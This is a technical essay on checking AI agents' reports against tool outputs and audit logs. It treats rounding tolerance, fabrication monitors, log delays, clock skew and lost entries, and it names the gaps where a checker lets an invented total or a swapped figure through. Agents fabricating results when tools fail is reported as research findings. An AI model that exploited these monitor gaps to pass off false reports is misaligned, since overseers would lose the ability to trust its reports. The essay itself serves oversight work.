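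Readers may take a rounded number as exact even when a tolerant checker accepts it as approximate. Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, argues that if speakers prefer short or familiar numbers, listeners have reason to take round ones as approximate. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, compared round and non-round counting numbers in four experiments and found that participants interpreted round numbers as exact, even though they recognised that speakers have more licence to use them loosely. Readers may interpret measurements, such as litres, less strictly than counts.

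Speakers adjust their rounding to the occasion. Katzir and Ariel describe an experiment by Mühlenbernd and Solt in which people who knew the exact time of a car accident rounded it more often when talking to a neighbour than in a witness statement to the police. An operator can ask for something similar by telling the agent to write "about" whenever it rounds. The checker can then apply a wide tolerance to figures marked "about" and a narrow one to the rest, which also seems to match how readers interpret them.

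### Switching normalisation rules off one at a time

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much individual rules matter. The study rescored 33,583 recorded runs by 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Because most of these tools always return the same output for the same arguments, Gurram could calculate what the correct call would have returned and compare the agent's answer with that. The comparison uses fixed rules and no language model. It has four parts:

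| Part | What must hold | Differences that the rules ignore or allow |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent ran every required call, in order where order matters | None in wording, since the part compares tool names |
| Parameters | Each call had the right arguments | Capitals, spaces and accents; date and time formats; the order of attendees or of two drugs; spelling of fixed options |
| State | The agent made exactly the changes that the task required | Not applicable to tasks that only read data |
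| Answer | Every required value is present, and every recognised value has a source | Means, minimums, maximums, ranges, unit conversions and one degree of temperature |

A run is correct only if it passes every part that applies. "Recognised values" include temperatures, dates, prices and names, which the software finds by pattern matching. They may come from the correct tool output or the user's question. The list of permitted calculations doesn't include sums, so the depot total would still need its own rule.

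Gurram then switched off or varied 20 of the scoring choices, one at a time, on runs by seven models. With all the rules in place, 46.8% of the runs counted as correct:

| Change | Runs counted as correct |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| No time normalisation | 44.1% |
| No means, ranges or other derived values | 45.0% |
| Only half the required values needed | 49.3% |

Removing time normalisation had at least as large an effect as any other single change to these choices. In the pool of 1,871 runs, it would have caused about 50 more to fail, or one in seventeen of those that had passed. Removing derived values would have caused about 34 more to fail. If the full validator passed these runs correctly, every one of these failures would have been a false alarm caused by a single missing rule.

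These figures probably understate the problem for ordinary reports. The tasks were short and came from templates, and Gurram wrote the rules while inspecting parts of the same data, so the rules fit formats already known to occur there. A checker used with a new agent or tool doesn't have that advantage.

Using the wrong reference lowered scores far more than omitting any format rule. The benchmark's own list of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks. Scoring runs against that list, instead of against calls that Gurram derived from the user's request, reduced the share marked correct to 27.5%.

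Some paraphrases are hard to judge even when the correct output is available. Three annotators labelled a sample of runs, and their majority verdict differed from the validator's in 18 cases. The recalculated outputs supported the validator in 16 of these and the annotators in none. In one of the two ambiguous cases, the agent had called an event "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands". Whether these count as the same title depends on whether the user would look for the event under the other name.

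### A rule against unfamiliar numbers

A production checker usually can't calculate the correct answer, but it can test whether the numbers in a report appear in the tools' output. Gurram tried this rule in a separate monitor, which withheld any answer containing a number that didn't appear in any output. In 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the rule withheld 62 answers at a precision of 0.24, meaning that the same model had answered only about 15 of those 62 tasks wrongly when it ran without the monitor. Withholding answers at random would have been more precise, since 56% of unmonitored answers counted as wrong.

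Some false alarms occurred because the software counted the wrong things as numbers. It picked up list numbering, so an answer that began "1." could fail because no tool had returned a 1. It also split year-month-day dates into their parts, so for "2026-10-07" it would look for a 10 and a 07.

The precision figure is doubtful. The labelling method marked an answer correct if it shared certain words with a reference text, but the reference texts described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") instead of giving the answer. On 100 runs that people also labelled, the method agreed with the human majority no better than chance. GPT-4o-mini also dates from 2024, and newer models may format their answers differently. The parsing mistakes don't depend on the labels or the model, though, and any checker that searches text for digits can make them.

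### Recomputing before searching for the number

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a monitor that recalculates totals. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made some tool calls fail or return incomplete data. A stronger model monitored each agent and could veto its final answer.

In an early version, the monitor asked that model whether the answer was fabricated. It issued 118 vetoes, which rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Kaynar and colleagues do not break down the other 33. They attribute the poor result to the model judging correctness without any means of verifying it.

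The later version leaves most of the work to ordinary code and applies a series of checks:

1. Code extracts the main values from the answer. If there are none, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks again on the next turn.
2. If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows that the tools returned and vetoes a mismatch.
3. Code vetoes an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output. This is the grounding check.
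4. A model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task. Its instructions tell it not to judge fabrication or arithmetic.

The recalculation has to come before the grounding veto because a correct total often doesn't appear in any tool output. If the fuel agent had reported exactly 47,850 litres, the grounding check would not have found that number and would have vetoed a true answer. If the three amounts are added first, the total matches and the answer passes. The rounded figure of 48,000 would still need a tolerance for rounding.

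A veto returns the answer to the agent with an instruction to correct it, and the agent may resubmit once. A false veto therefore doesn't necessarily discard a correct answer, but the agent might replace it with a wrong one.

Across 2,100 runs with planned faults, correct answers rose from 45.6% without the monitor to 56.3% with it. Fabricated answers, those that asserted wrong or unsupported values, fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The series of checks produced only part of this gain. Once an error had appeared, the monitor also reviewed each step the agent took and could send it instructions, which improved recovery during the task. Without the fourth check, 54.7% of answers were correct and 13.4% were fabricated. One of the four agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated less with the monitor, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

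Some false vetoes remained. When a task asked for a value derived from a total, such as a converted total, the recalculation step sometimes misread what it was supposed to calculate and rejected a correct answer. Suppose the rows are in litres and the user wants gallons. The code adds up the litres, compares the sum with a figure in gallons and finds a mismatch. This can happen even if the code handles unit conversions and sums correctly when each is needed alone. Kaynar and colleagues do not report how many of these vetoes occurred, but they consider the monitor's measured benefit understated because of them.

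### What the looser rules let through

Switching to a looser matching rule, one that accepts everything the stricter rule accepts and more, can't add a false alarm. It also can't catch any false claim that the stricter rule missed, and in practice it will usually miss some that the stricter rule caught, as the last column of the opening table illustrates.

The grounding check that Kaynar and colleagues use vetoes an answer only if *none* of its main values appears in the tools' output, so an answer with one genuine figure can pass even if another is invented. Gurram requires a source for every recognised value, which closes that gap but gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. This rule checks only that a value belongs to the task, not that it belongs to the right item. If the fuel agent swapped two depots' amounts, reporting 15,900 litres for depot A and 16,200 for depot B,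 both numbers would still have a source.

Accepting calculated values quickly makes it easier for false claims to pass. A set of *n* amounts has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sums, counting each amount alone. Three depots give seven, including 32,100 litres for A and B. A checker that accepted any possible sum would therefore pass "total demand is 32,100 litres", although that total leaves out depot C. Twenty amounts give more than a million sums, and with a tolerance added, many invented totals would match one. The checker has to identify which sum the claim refers to before adding, even though a mistake there can produce a false veto.

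Correct arithmetic on incomplete data is harder to catch. In one run that Kaynar and colleagues describe, a faulty tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue across all rows as $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Recalculating from the returned rows would give the same wrong total. When faults returned partial data like this, the full monitor reduced the rate of fabricated answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the fourth check, the rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than with no monitor. The monitor acted only after a visible error, which a shortened table doesn't produce, and it did nothing in 224 of 324 such runs. Comparing the number of rows received with the number in the table would catch this case if the tool reports both.

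The word-matching method behind the labels in Gurram's monitor test is very loose. It counted 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's runs as correct, while the four-part validator passed only 5.6% of the same runs. The model had executed no tool in 94% of them. Its answers passed word matching because they named the right city or event, which the model could have copied from the question.

An operator can reduce false alarms by setting a separate tolerance for each kind of value. Account numbers and file names need an exact match after trivial clean-up, times need a time zone, and quantities can have a rounding rule that depends on where the number will be used. The fuel total may appear as "about 48,000 litres" in a daily summary, but the invoice should have 47,850.

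## Log entries that arrive late or out of order

A checker can't add up the depots' amounts or convert a time zone until the relevant entries are in the log. In the depot example, the call to depot A succeeded at 09:58, but its entry did not appear until 10:04, four minutes after the checker looked for it.

The agent did not have to wait for that entry, because a tool returns its result directly to the agent, while the log entry takes a separate and usually slower route.

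### From the action to a searchable entry

Microsoft's documentation for Azure Monitor, a service that collects logs from many machines, describes this route in stages:

1. **Collection.** A small program on the machine picks up the event. It collects Windows events immediately but polls some Linux measurements only every 30 seconds.
2. **Buffering.** To keep its own workload light, the program stores entries locally and uploads them in batches, every 30 seconds to 2 minutes depending on the type of data.
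3. **Transport.** The batch crosses the network, which can add unexpected delays.
4. **Ingestion and indexing.** The service parses the entries, stores them and makes them searchable. This usually takes less than 10 seconds, but custom logs can take a few minutes longer.

An agent often writes its report seconds after its last tool call, so the final actions of a run are the most likely to still be missing from the log. These are often the actions the user cares about most, such as sending a message or deploying code. The harness can avoid nearly all of this logging delay by writing each call to a local file as it returns. But a checker that needs evidence from outside the harness has to use other systems' logs, whose entries can arrive much later.

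Cloud providers publish delivery times for their audit logs, which record who did what in an account. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives the times for logs of calls to Amazon's cloud services. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* gives them for Purview, which records activity in products such as Exchange and Teams. Google publishes a separate time for each log in Workspace, its office suite.

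| Audit log | Usual delay | Longer delays |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed | If the customer's storage is unreachable, AWS keeps trying for 30 days |
| Microsoft Purview | 60 to 90 minutes for core services | Other services may take longer, and Microsoft commits to no specific time |
| Google Workspace | A couple of minutes for Gmail, Drive and administrator events | Calendar events can take a couple of hours, and some records of app permissions a few hours |

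Claims in the same report can therefore become checkable hours apart. Suppose an agent edits a document in Google Drive and then adds a meeting to the calendar. Ten minutes later, a checker will probably find a log entry for the edit but none for the meeting.

### The probability of a false alarm

Let *F*(*w*) be the share of entries that are visible within a time *w* of the action. If a true claim depends on one log event, and the checker looks for it *w* after the action, then:

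P(false alarm) = 1 − *F*(*w*)

A simple assumption is that delays follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, so that 1 − *F*(*w*) = *e*^(−*w*/*m*). The table uses a mean of 2 minutes. Its last column is for a claim that needs three entries with independent delays, and gives the probability that at least one delay exceeds *w*, which is 1 − *F*(*w*)³.

| Time since the action | False alarm, one entry | False alarm, three entries |
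|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 36.8% | 74.7% |
| 5 minutes | 8.2% | 22.7% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Entries that travel in the same batch arrive together, which brings the last column closer to the middle one.

The checker looked for depot A's entry two minutes after the call, when the model gives a 36.8% chance of a false alarm. The entry actually took six minutes to arrive, and under the model about one entry in twenty would take longer. The result also depends on when the wait starts. If the checker had waited five minutes from the call, it would have looked at 10:03, a minute before the entry arrived. If it had waited five minutes from the report, it would have looked at 10:05 and found the entry.

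Real delays can differ considerably from this model. The security company Tracebit measured a week of CloudTrail deliveries to its own AWS accounts (Cox, 2023, *How fast is CloudTrail today?*). The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and the 99th percentile was just over five. Fewer than 1 event in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours. An exponential distribution with the same average would put 1.8% of events beyond ten minutes and practically none beyond an hour, so it predicts too many moderate delays and far too few extreme ones.

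Cox suggests, based on the data and without access to AWS's internal design, that the first event starts a five-minute timer and CloudTrail delivers everything it has collected when the timer runs out. In a busy account, delays would then be spread evenly between zero and five minutes, and a checker that waited two minutes would raise a false alarm on 60% of true claims. In a region with very little activity, nearly every event took the full five minutes. An agent working alone at night could easily face the same delay, and a checker that waited four minutes would flag almost everything the agent had done.

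Outages cause much longer delays. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of actions happen during an outage that holds their entries back for six hours, while the rest follow the exponential model. For any wait shorter than six hours:

1 − *F*(*w*) = 0.99 × *e*^(−*w*/2) + 0.01, with *w* in minutes

The false alarm rate is 1.7% if the checker waits ten minutes and 1.0% if it waits thirty. The rate then stays at 1.0% until the outage ends. These false alarms also come in clusters, because an outage delays the entries of every agent working at the time. A sudden burst of flags on unrelated agents is a reason to inspect the logging system before questioning the reports.

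### Links that are down for hours

Military communications are an extreme case. A link may be slow, unreliable or unavailable, conditions the US Department of Defense calls "denied, disrupted, intermittent and limited" (DDIL).

An agent might order spare parts aboard a patrol ship whose satellite link works for ten minutes every six hours. The crew sends the agent's report first because it is only a few sentences long. The log is much larger and may have to wait for the next connection. Until the log arrives, a checker at headquarters has a complete report and no log entries, and it will flag every claim unless it can return "undetermined".

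A checker running aboard the ship can read the log without waiting for the link. Headquarters then receives the report with a verdict, but it has to trust software it can't inspect until the log arrives.

A long interruption can also change the times in the log. According to Microsoft, Azure Monitor replaces an event's time with the time of receipt if the event time is more than two days earlier. If the ship were out of contact from Monday to Thursday, an order placed on Monday would appear under Thursday's date, and the true claim "I ordered the pump on Monday" would seem to conflict with the log.

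### How a test can appear to come before an edit

Coding agents often claim to have tested their final version, which is true only if they ran a test after the last edit. Suppose an agent edits a file on a laptop at 14:00:05 and runs the tests on a server at 14:00:07. The laptop's clock is four seconds fast, a difference known as clock skew, so the log dates the edit to 14:00:09. A checker that sorts the entries by time puts the test before the edit and flags the true claim as false.

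Depot A was flagged because support was missing, but here the log seems to contradict the report, and a reviewer is likely to take a contradiction more seriously. The edit and the test appear in reverse order whenever the clock that timestamped the edit is ahead of the one that timestamped the test by more than the time between the two events. Agents work quickly, so a difference of a few seconds can be enough.

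A log entry can show the wrong time even when the clocks are right. Elastic, which makes log-search software, warns that the main time field may contain either the time in the original entry or the time when its collector read that entry. If the collector reads the edit log late, the edit can appear to follow the test.

Sorting by arrival can put entries in the wrong order, because a test entry may arrive quickly while the edit entry waits in a buffer. Position in a file can be just as misleading. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* warns that events in CloudTrail files "don't appear in any specific order". AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* explains that each event's timestamp comes from the clock of the machine that handled the request. AWS services generally synchronise their clocks over the network, but small differences remain. *A Survey of Challenges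 for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) notes that when machines have separate clocks, it may be impossible to determine the order of events on different machines.

A checker can allow for this uncertainty. Let *T*ₑ and *T*ₜ be the logged times of the edit and the test, and suppose that each clock is within *σ* of the true time. Then:

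- if *T*ₜ − *T*ₑ > 2*σ*, the test came after the edit;
- if *T*ₑ − *T*ₜ > 2*σ*, the test came before the edit;
- otherwise, the order is undetermined.

In the laptop example, the logged times differ by two seconds. If the clocks may be wrong by up to five seconds, the checker has no reason to flag the report.

Researchers in runtime verification, which checks running systems against formal rules, have worked out similar limits for messages that arrive late. *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) divides a delay into a fixed part, latency, and a varying part, jitter. In its example, event *a* must happen within 10 milliseconds and event *b* must not happen within 20. The monitor receives *a* at 17.3 and *b* at 27.1. If the system followed the rule, the message for *a* took at least 7.3 milliseconds and the message for *b* took at most 7.1.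 If the jitter is below 0.2 milliseconds, these can't both be true, so the system broke the rule whatever the latency was. With jitter of up to 0.3 milliseconds and latency anywhere between 4.5 and 8, the monitor can't determine whether the system broke the rule. A constant delay leaves the order of events intact, so an operator who wants reliable ordering should worry more about variation in the delay than about its average.

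Dropping order rules altogether would be a mistake, because agents do get the order wrong. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested seven models on artificial workflows with strict rules about which tools to call and when. The overall order of calls was the weakest part of every model's performance. Their software numbers the calls as they occur and so doesn't depend on clocks. It can express a rule such as:

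G(edit → F test)

G means "always" and F means "at some later point", so the rule requires a test at some point after every edit. While the agent is still working, the rule can't fail, because a test could still follow. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check rules of this kind only after the run ends. A checker that relies on a delayed log must wait even longer, because the agent may finish before the entry for its last test arrives.

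### Waiting for the log

The simplest remedy is to wait before checking. Under the exponential model, the wait needed to bring false alarms down to a share *α* is:

*w* = *m* × ln(1/*α*)

With a mean delay of 2 minutes, it takes 9.2 minutes for the share of entries still missing to fall to 1%, and 13.8 minutes for it to fall to 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction adds 4.6 minutes, if there are no outages. With Purview, even the typical delay is more than an hour, and a flag that late may be useless for stopping a payment or delivery. Setting a separate wait for each log at least keeps the slowest one from delaying the check of every claim.

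A fixed wait runs out even if the log has stopped receiving entries. Stream processing, the continuous analysis of incoming data, has a more flexible device called a watermark, which is an estimate of the time up to which the log is complete. A watermark of 09:55 means that the system estimates it has received entries for all events that happened before 09:55. *The Dataflow Model* (Akidau et al., 2015) makes watermarks part of a general method for handling data that arrives out of order.

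If the watermark were at 09:55 at 10:00, the checker would return "undetermined" for the 09:58 call to depot A. It would raise a flag only if the watermark passed 09:58 and the log still had no entry for the call. A well-designed watermark stops advancing during an outage, so the checker keeps returning "undetermined" for calls later than the watermark.

But watermarks are often estimates, and Akidau and colleagues note that they can be too fast or too slow. A fast one passes before the last entries have arrived, and a slow one may be held back by a single faulty machine while everything else is ready. Stream-processing systems therefore often add an "allowed lateness", a period after the watermark passes in which late entries can still change a result. If the watermark had wrongly passed 09:58 at 10:02, five minutes of allowed lateness would have let the 10:04 entry correct the verdict.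 It would not have helped with a 16-hour delay, and a longer allowance requires the system to store more unfinished results.

Azure Monitor's collector sends a "heartbeat" entry once a minute, so a recent heartbeat shows that entries from that machine are arriving. But Microsoft warns that different types of data from one collector can have different delays, so a heartbeat from 10:03 does not prove that the entries for all tool calls before 10:03 have arrived.

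### Flags that the checker can withdraw

An operator who can't wait may prefer a provisional flag, which the checker raises at once and withdraws if the missing entry appears. Depot A would show "no entry yet" at 10:00 and "supported" at 10:04.

Until then, the checker has to treat the missing entry as unknown, which is what Zhao's third verdict is for. Ferrando and Malvone (2024) point out in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* that standard monitors treat a missing fact as false. Their own monitor has one symbol for a fact being true and another for it being false, and it treats the fact as unknown when it has neither symbol.

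*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) shows that a monitor can often reach a firm verdict before all the log entries arrive. Under one of the paper's rules, a customer who makes a transaction above $2,000 must not make another for three days. Once the monitor has received two transactions that break this rule, the violation is certain, because no late entry can undo it. The monitor can confirm that the customer complied only once it has complete information about all three days. The method is designed so that filling a gap in the log never reverses a firm verdict. Sorting all the entries first would also be safe, but it would delay reports of violations that the monitor could already detect.

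The same reasoning applies to "I tested the final version". If the log contains an edit followed by a test, a simple checker will pass the claim, but the entry for a later edit may not have arrived yet. Late entries can therefore make a checker pass false claims as well as flag true ones.

Even a complete set of entries can change. CloudTrail has an "addendum" field for events that AWS delivers late or corrects afterwards. According to AWS, the field gives the reason, which can be a delivery delay, a service outage or updated data, and for updated data it also includes the original event's identifier. A checker can use the field to reopen the affected verdicts, including passes. Reopening verdicts goes beyond what Basin and colleagues guarantee, because they assume that new information adds to the record without correcting it. They also caution that a verdict may be valid only for the timestamps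 the monitor received.

Provisional flags work badly when an irreversible action depends on them. If a flag automatically cancels an order, withdrawing the flag four minutes later doesn't restore the order.

### Identifiers instead of clocks

A checker can sometimes tell which of two events came first without comparing timestamps. Version control gives each saved version of the code its own identifier. If the test log includes the identifier of a version that contains the edit, the test must have run after the edit, even if the timestamps suggest otherwise.

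Leslie Lamport described a more general method in 1978. Each machine keeps a counter, raises it at every event and includes its value in the messages it sends. A machine that receives a message sets its own counter higher than the number in the message. If one event could have influenced another, the later one always has the higher number, but an unrelated event can have a higher number too. The method can't establish the order of two events with no chain of messages between them, but many claims don't depend on order. An agent that contacted depots A and B separately can report both calls without saying which came first.

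Identifiers also help the checker find the right entry. AWS returns a request identifier with its response, which it says customers can use to match a log event to the request. If the harness saves that identifier, the checker can search for it instead of guessing from times and tool names. The entry still has to arrive, and every system on the route has to preserve the identifier, which is hard to arrange when another company runs the mail gateway or the depot's server.

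### Writing the entry before confirming the action

The most thorough remedy is for the software that runs the tool to save the log entry and wait for the log to confirm the save before returning "success" to the agent. Every success the agent receives then has a log entry before the agent can report it.

This slows every action by the time it takes to write the entry, so the log has to be fast. If an agent had to wait five minutes for CloudTrail after each of 59 actions, the median number in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, it would wait nearly five hours in total. Writing to a local log takes a fraction of a second, and the software can copy the entries to a central log later. The checker should then read the local copy.

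The design also makes the agent depend on the log. If the log fails, the operator must either stop the agent or let it continue without entries, which brings back the original problem. An entry written before the action proves only that the agent was about to act, so the software needs a second entry for the result. An operator can impose this rule only on its own tools, so the depot's server will still confirm an order whether or not its audit log is up to date.

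### Decisions before the log is complete

Sometimes the operator has to decide before the log entry arrives. Suppose depot A's supplier needs a final answer by 10:02, but the entry for the call doesn't appear until 10:04. A provisional flag would still be in place when the deadline passed.

The operator could look in the supplier's ordering system for a request for 16,200 litres. This avoids the log's delay, but the ordering system may also be delayed, and some actions leave nothing to inspect. If the operator still doesn't know by 10:02 whether the order was placed, they have to act on the report and an incomplete log. The better choice then depends on whether it would be worse to order the fuel twice or to leave the depot without it.

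## Actions that left no entry in the log

Depot A's entry was late, so waiting a few more minutes would have removed the flag. At depot C, a sub-agent sent the request under its own run identifier and the checker searched only under the main agent's, so waiting would not have helped. Other actions never produce a log entry, or produce one that disappears before anyone checks it, so a true claim about them has no match.

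### Entries that the software never writes

Many systems keep only a sample of their logs because logging everything is expensive. If a system keeps 10% of runs, about nine in ten true reports have no log to match, but a checker with a list of the sampled runs can skip reports from the others. Sampling individual events causes more trouble. If the system keeps each event independently with a probability of 10%, it keeps all three depot requests in only about one run in a thousand (0.1³).

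Other logs record that an event happened but not what it contained. An earlier edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* advised against capturing user input or model output by default, because such text can be sensitive and large. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, the current conventions put this text in a separate event that developers must switch on and that some programming languages don't support yet. In an example from the database company Greptime (2026), one line of code starts recording model calls made through OpenAI's Python library, but recording prompts and answers requires another setting. A log with these defaults can show that an agent called a model at 09:57, but not what the model answered.

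The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development", and existing libraries are supposed to keep using their older version of the conventions by default. Two agents can therefore follow the same standard but use different field names, and a checker that looks only for the newer names will find nothing from a library that uses the older ones.

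A harness may also fail to record events that its programmers overlooked. SWE-agent, for example, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three at once, SWE-agent asks for a single call and saves neither the model's reply nor its own refusal. An agent could then truthfully report, "My first attempt was rejected, so I ran the commands one at a time," but the log would not contain the rejected attempt. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with a second log from outside the harness and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

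Some work happens where the logging software can't record it. If an agent writes a script that contacts three depots, the harness may record only one shell command. If the agent uses a tool on another company's server, the details are in that company's log. Caching can also leave a check out of a log. An agent that checks a delivery price twice may get the second answer from a stored copy, so the supplier's log shows one request although the agent truthfully reports two checks.

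### Entries that disappear

If entries enter the logging software's buffer faster than they leave, the buffer fills, and the software must either discard entries or make the program wait. If 12,000 entries enter each second and 10,000 leave, a buffer that holds 50,000 entries fills in 25 seconds.

*Ellipsis* (2022) describes how Linux Audit, the operating system's built-in facility for recording system calls, can lose log entries. The test ran the main loop of a small drone's flight-control software 100,000 times at each of four speeds. Linux Audit lost entries at every tested speed above 100 loops a second because its buffer, which had room for 50,000 entries, overflowed.

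Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, measured how much several monitoring tools lose. They generated a known number of events, counted how many each tool recorded, and calculated:

loss = 1 − (events recorded ÷ events expected)

The workloads were 50,000 web connections, 50,000 new files and 50,000 starts of a small program. Four of the tools build a graph from system events, showing which program created or changed what, and they lost 90–100% of events in most workloads. SPADE, which relies on Linux Audit, lost 91–99%. A fifth tool, eAudit, lost nothing, although it monitored the most kinds of event. It writes a plain stream of events instead of building a graph and gives each processor core its own buffer.

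These workloads were deliberate bursts, and the tools had their default settings, so the percentages can't be used to estimate losses for an agent that makes 59 tool calls in half an hour. They are more relevant when one tool call starts thousands of processes, as compiling a large program can. An operator can also use the method to test a log, by having an agent make 1,000 harmless calls under a realistic load and counting the entries. If all 1,000 appear, the loss rate is probably below 0.3%, because a log that lost 0.3% of entries at random would keep all 1,000 only about 5% of the time.

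A log entry can also lack the detail needed to check a claim. A log that keeps only the first 500 characters of each tool output will often cut off a test summary, which usually comes last. Redaction might replace an email address with asterisks, so a reader can confirm that the agent sent a message but not that it went to the right person. Most logging systems also delete entries after a set period. If the system keeps entries for 30 days and a dispute arises six weeks after the run, no entries will remain to support the report's claims.

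### Depot C and work under another identity

Depot C's entry was intact in the sub-agent's log, but nothing connected the sub-agent's run identifier to the main agent's. The harness can connect the two by recording in the main agent's log when it starts a sub-agent and the sub-agent's run identifier.

This helps only if the sub-agent's records reach the place where the checker looks. *Tool Receipts*, which documents a feature of the agent runtime ZeroClaw, describes a case where they don't. ZeroClaw issues a signed receipt for each tool call and can list the receipts at the end of a reply. The list includes a sub-agent's receipts if the main agent waited for it to finish. It omits those of a background sub-agent, because ZeroClaw assembles the list before that sub-agent finishes. If the fuel agent had delegated depot C to a background sub-agent, its reply would have ended with receipts for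 A and B only, and a reader might reasonably conclude that it had skipped C.

Checking the receipt later may not work either. ZeroClaw signs receipts with a key that exists only in memory and changes at every restart, so after a restart it can't verify earlier receipts. Its developers plan a permanent database of receipts but have not released one.

Someone else's work can also look like the agent's if they share an account, as with the extra email in Zhao's case. If that agent had reported, "I sent only three emails," a checker that attributed all the account's emails to the agent would flag the claim, even if a colleague had sent the fourth. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each message.

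### When a claim needs fifty entries

Small losses add up when a claim depends on many events. If a log records each event independently with probability *p*, the probability that it contains all *n* events behind a claim is:

P(complete support) = *p*ⁿ

If a true claim covers 50 events, and each independently has a 99% chance of being in the log, the chance that all 50 are there is 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605. A checker that requires all 50 would therefore raise a false alarm on 39.5% of such claims.

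| Chance that the log records an event | 1 event needed | 10 events needed | 50 events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

To have complete support for 99% of 50-event claims, the log could lose only about one event in 5,000.

In about three-quarters of the false alarms at 99%, the log is missing only one of the 50 events. A checker that reports "49 of 50 found" is much more useful to the reviewer than one that only raises a flag, but the reviewer still can't tell from the count whether the agent skipped the missing action or its log entry was lost.

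Log entries are rarely lost independently, because a full buffer or an outage tends to remove many at once. If 1% of runs lost every entry and the others lost none, the average loss would still be 1%, but 99% of the 50-event claims would have all 50 events in the log. The average loss rate is therefore not enough to predict how many false alarms a checker will raise.

### "All", "only" and "did not"

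A single action by an agent often leaves several independent traces, and any one of them may be enough to confirm a report of it. If three systems each record a request to depot C 99% of the time, and their losses are independent, all three will miss it only once in a million requests. A claim about *all* the depots or *all* the files lacks this protection, because every item needs its own evidence.

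Claims with "only" or "did not" are harder to support, since no single entry can establish them. A log can prove "I didn't touch the production database" only if the log is complete. If an agent makes 59 tool calls and the log has a 99% chance of recording each one, the log will be complete in about 55% of runs, and an ordinary log doesn't show which runs those are.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's rule passes every "did not" claim that has no matching entry, so it lets a false claim through whenever the log has lost the relevant event. If a two-verdict checker instead required proof that the log was complete, it would flag nearly every such claim.

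A missing entry is still evidence that the agent didn't act, but its strength depends on how many events the log loses. Suppose 2% of "I didn't touch it" claims are false, and each false claim involves a single event. If the log records 99% of events, finding no entry lowers the chance that the claim is false from 2% to about 0.02%. If the log loses 95% of events, as some of the tools in Houssel and colleagues' tests did, the chance only falls to 1.9%. This calculation assumes that losses are unrelated to what the agent did, which is wrong if, for example, a large deletion overloads the buffer and causes the record of that deletion to be lost.

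### Numbering events to expose gaps

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies how a checker can establish that its evidence is complete. In the paper, a swarm of robots reports events to a central verifier over unreliable links. Reports may arrive late or never, but the robots don't forge them. Agents, sub-agents and tool servers that send entries to a shared log are in much the same position.

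Each sender numbers its events 1, 2, 3 and so on, without skipping any. If event 4 arrives but event 3 doesn't, then event 3 must have happened, and its entry is either lost or late. Numbering alone doesn't reveal losses at the end of a series, because no later number arrives. To cover these, each sender periodically sends the highest number it has used and the current time.

Suppose the sub-agent for depot C logs four events, the third of which is the fuel request:

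| What reaches the checker | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|
| Events 1, 2 and 4 | Event 3 happened, but its entry is missing |
| Events 1 and 2 | Nothing about later events |
| Events 1 and 2, then "highest number 4 at 10:00" | Entries 3 and 4 are missing |
| Events 1 to 4, then "highest number 4 at 10:00" | The log is complete up to 10:00 |
| Nothing | The sub-agent may be idle or cut off |

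To interpret complete silence from a sub-agent, the checker has to assume a limit on how long messages take to arrive. If the sub-agent is supposed to send a message every minute and messages normally arrive within ten seconds, the checker can mark the sub-agent's log as unavailable after two minutes without one. Without a limit, a missing message could always still be on its way.

These messages can also support claims that an agent did not do something. Suppose every system that could have recorded a deletion has sent its highest entry number as of 10:00. If the checker has all the entries up to those numbers and none is a deletion, the agent deleted nothing before 10:00. This holds only if the list of systems is complete and each system numbers its entries correctly.

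Kekatos and colleagues tested the effect of dropping the highest-number message in a simulated swarm of four drones, using nominal message sizes. The message took 24 of the 364 bytes that each drone sent per reporting period, so dropping it saved less than 7%. Without it, the verifier missed a violation while reporting complete evidence in 25 of 72 checks. The verifier made no such errors when the drones kept the message but sent only half the event reports. However, it returned "unknown" in all 69 checks, because the message shows whether evidence is missing but can't replace it.

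Detecting lost entries also depends on which software assigns the numbers. In another simulation, Kekatos and colleagues destroyed a relay between the drones and the verifier, along with reports it had not yet forwarded. The loss went unnoticed for the rest of the mission when the relay assigned the numbers, but appeared as a gap at the affected drone's next report when the drones assigned them. An agent's tool or harness should likewise number each event before any sampling or buffering, because a log server that numbers entries on arrival produces an unbroken series even when entries were lost on the way.

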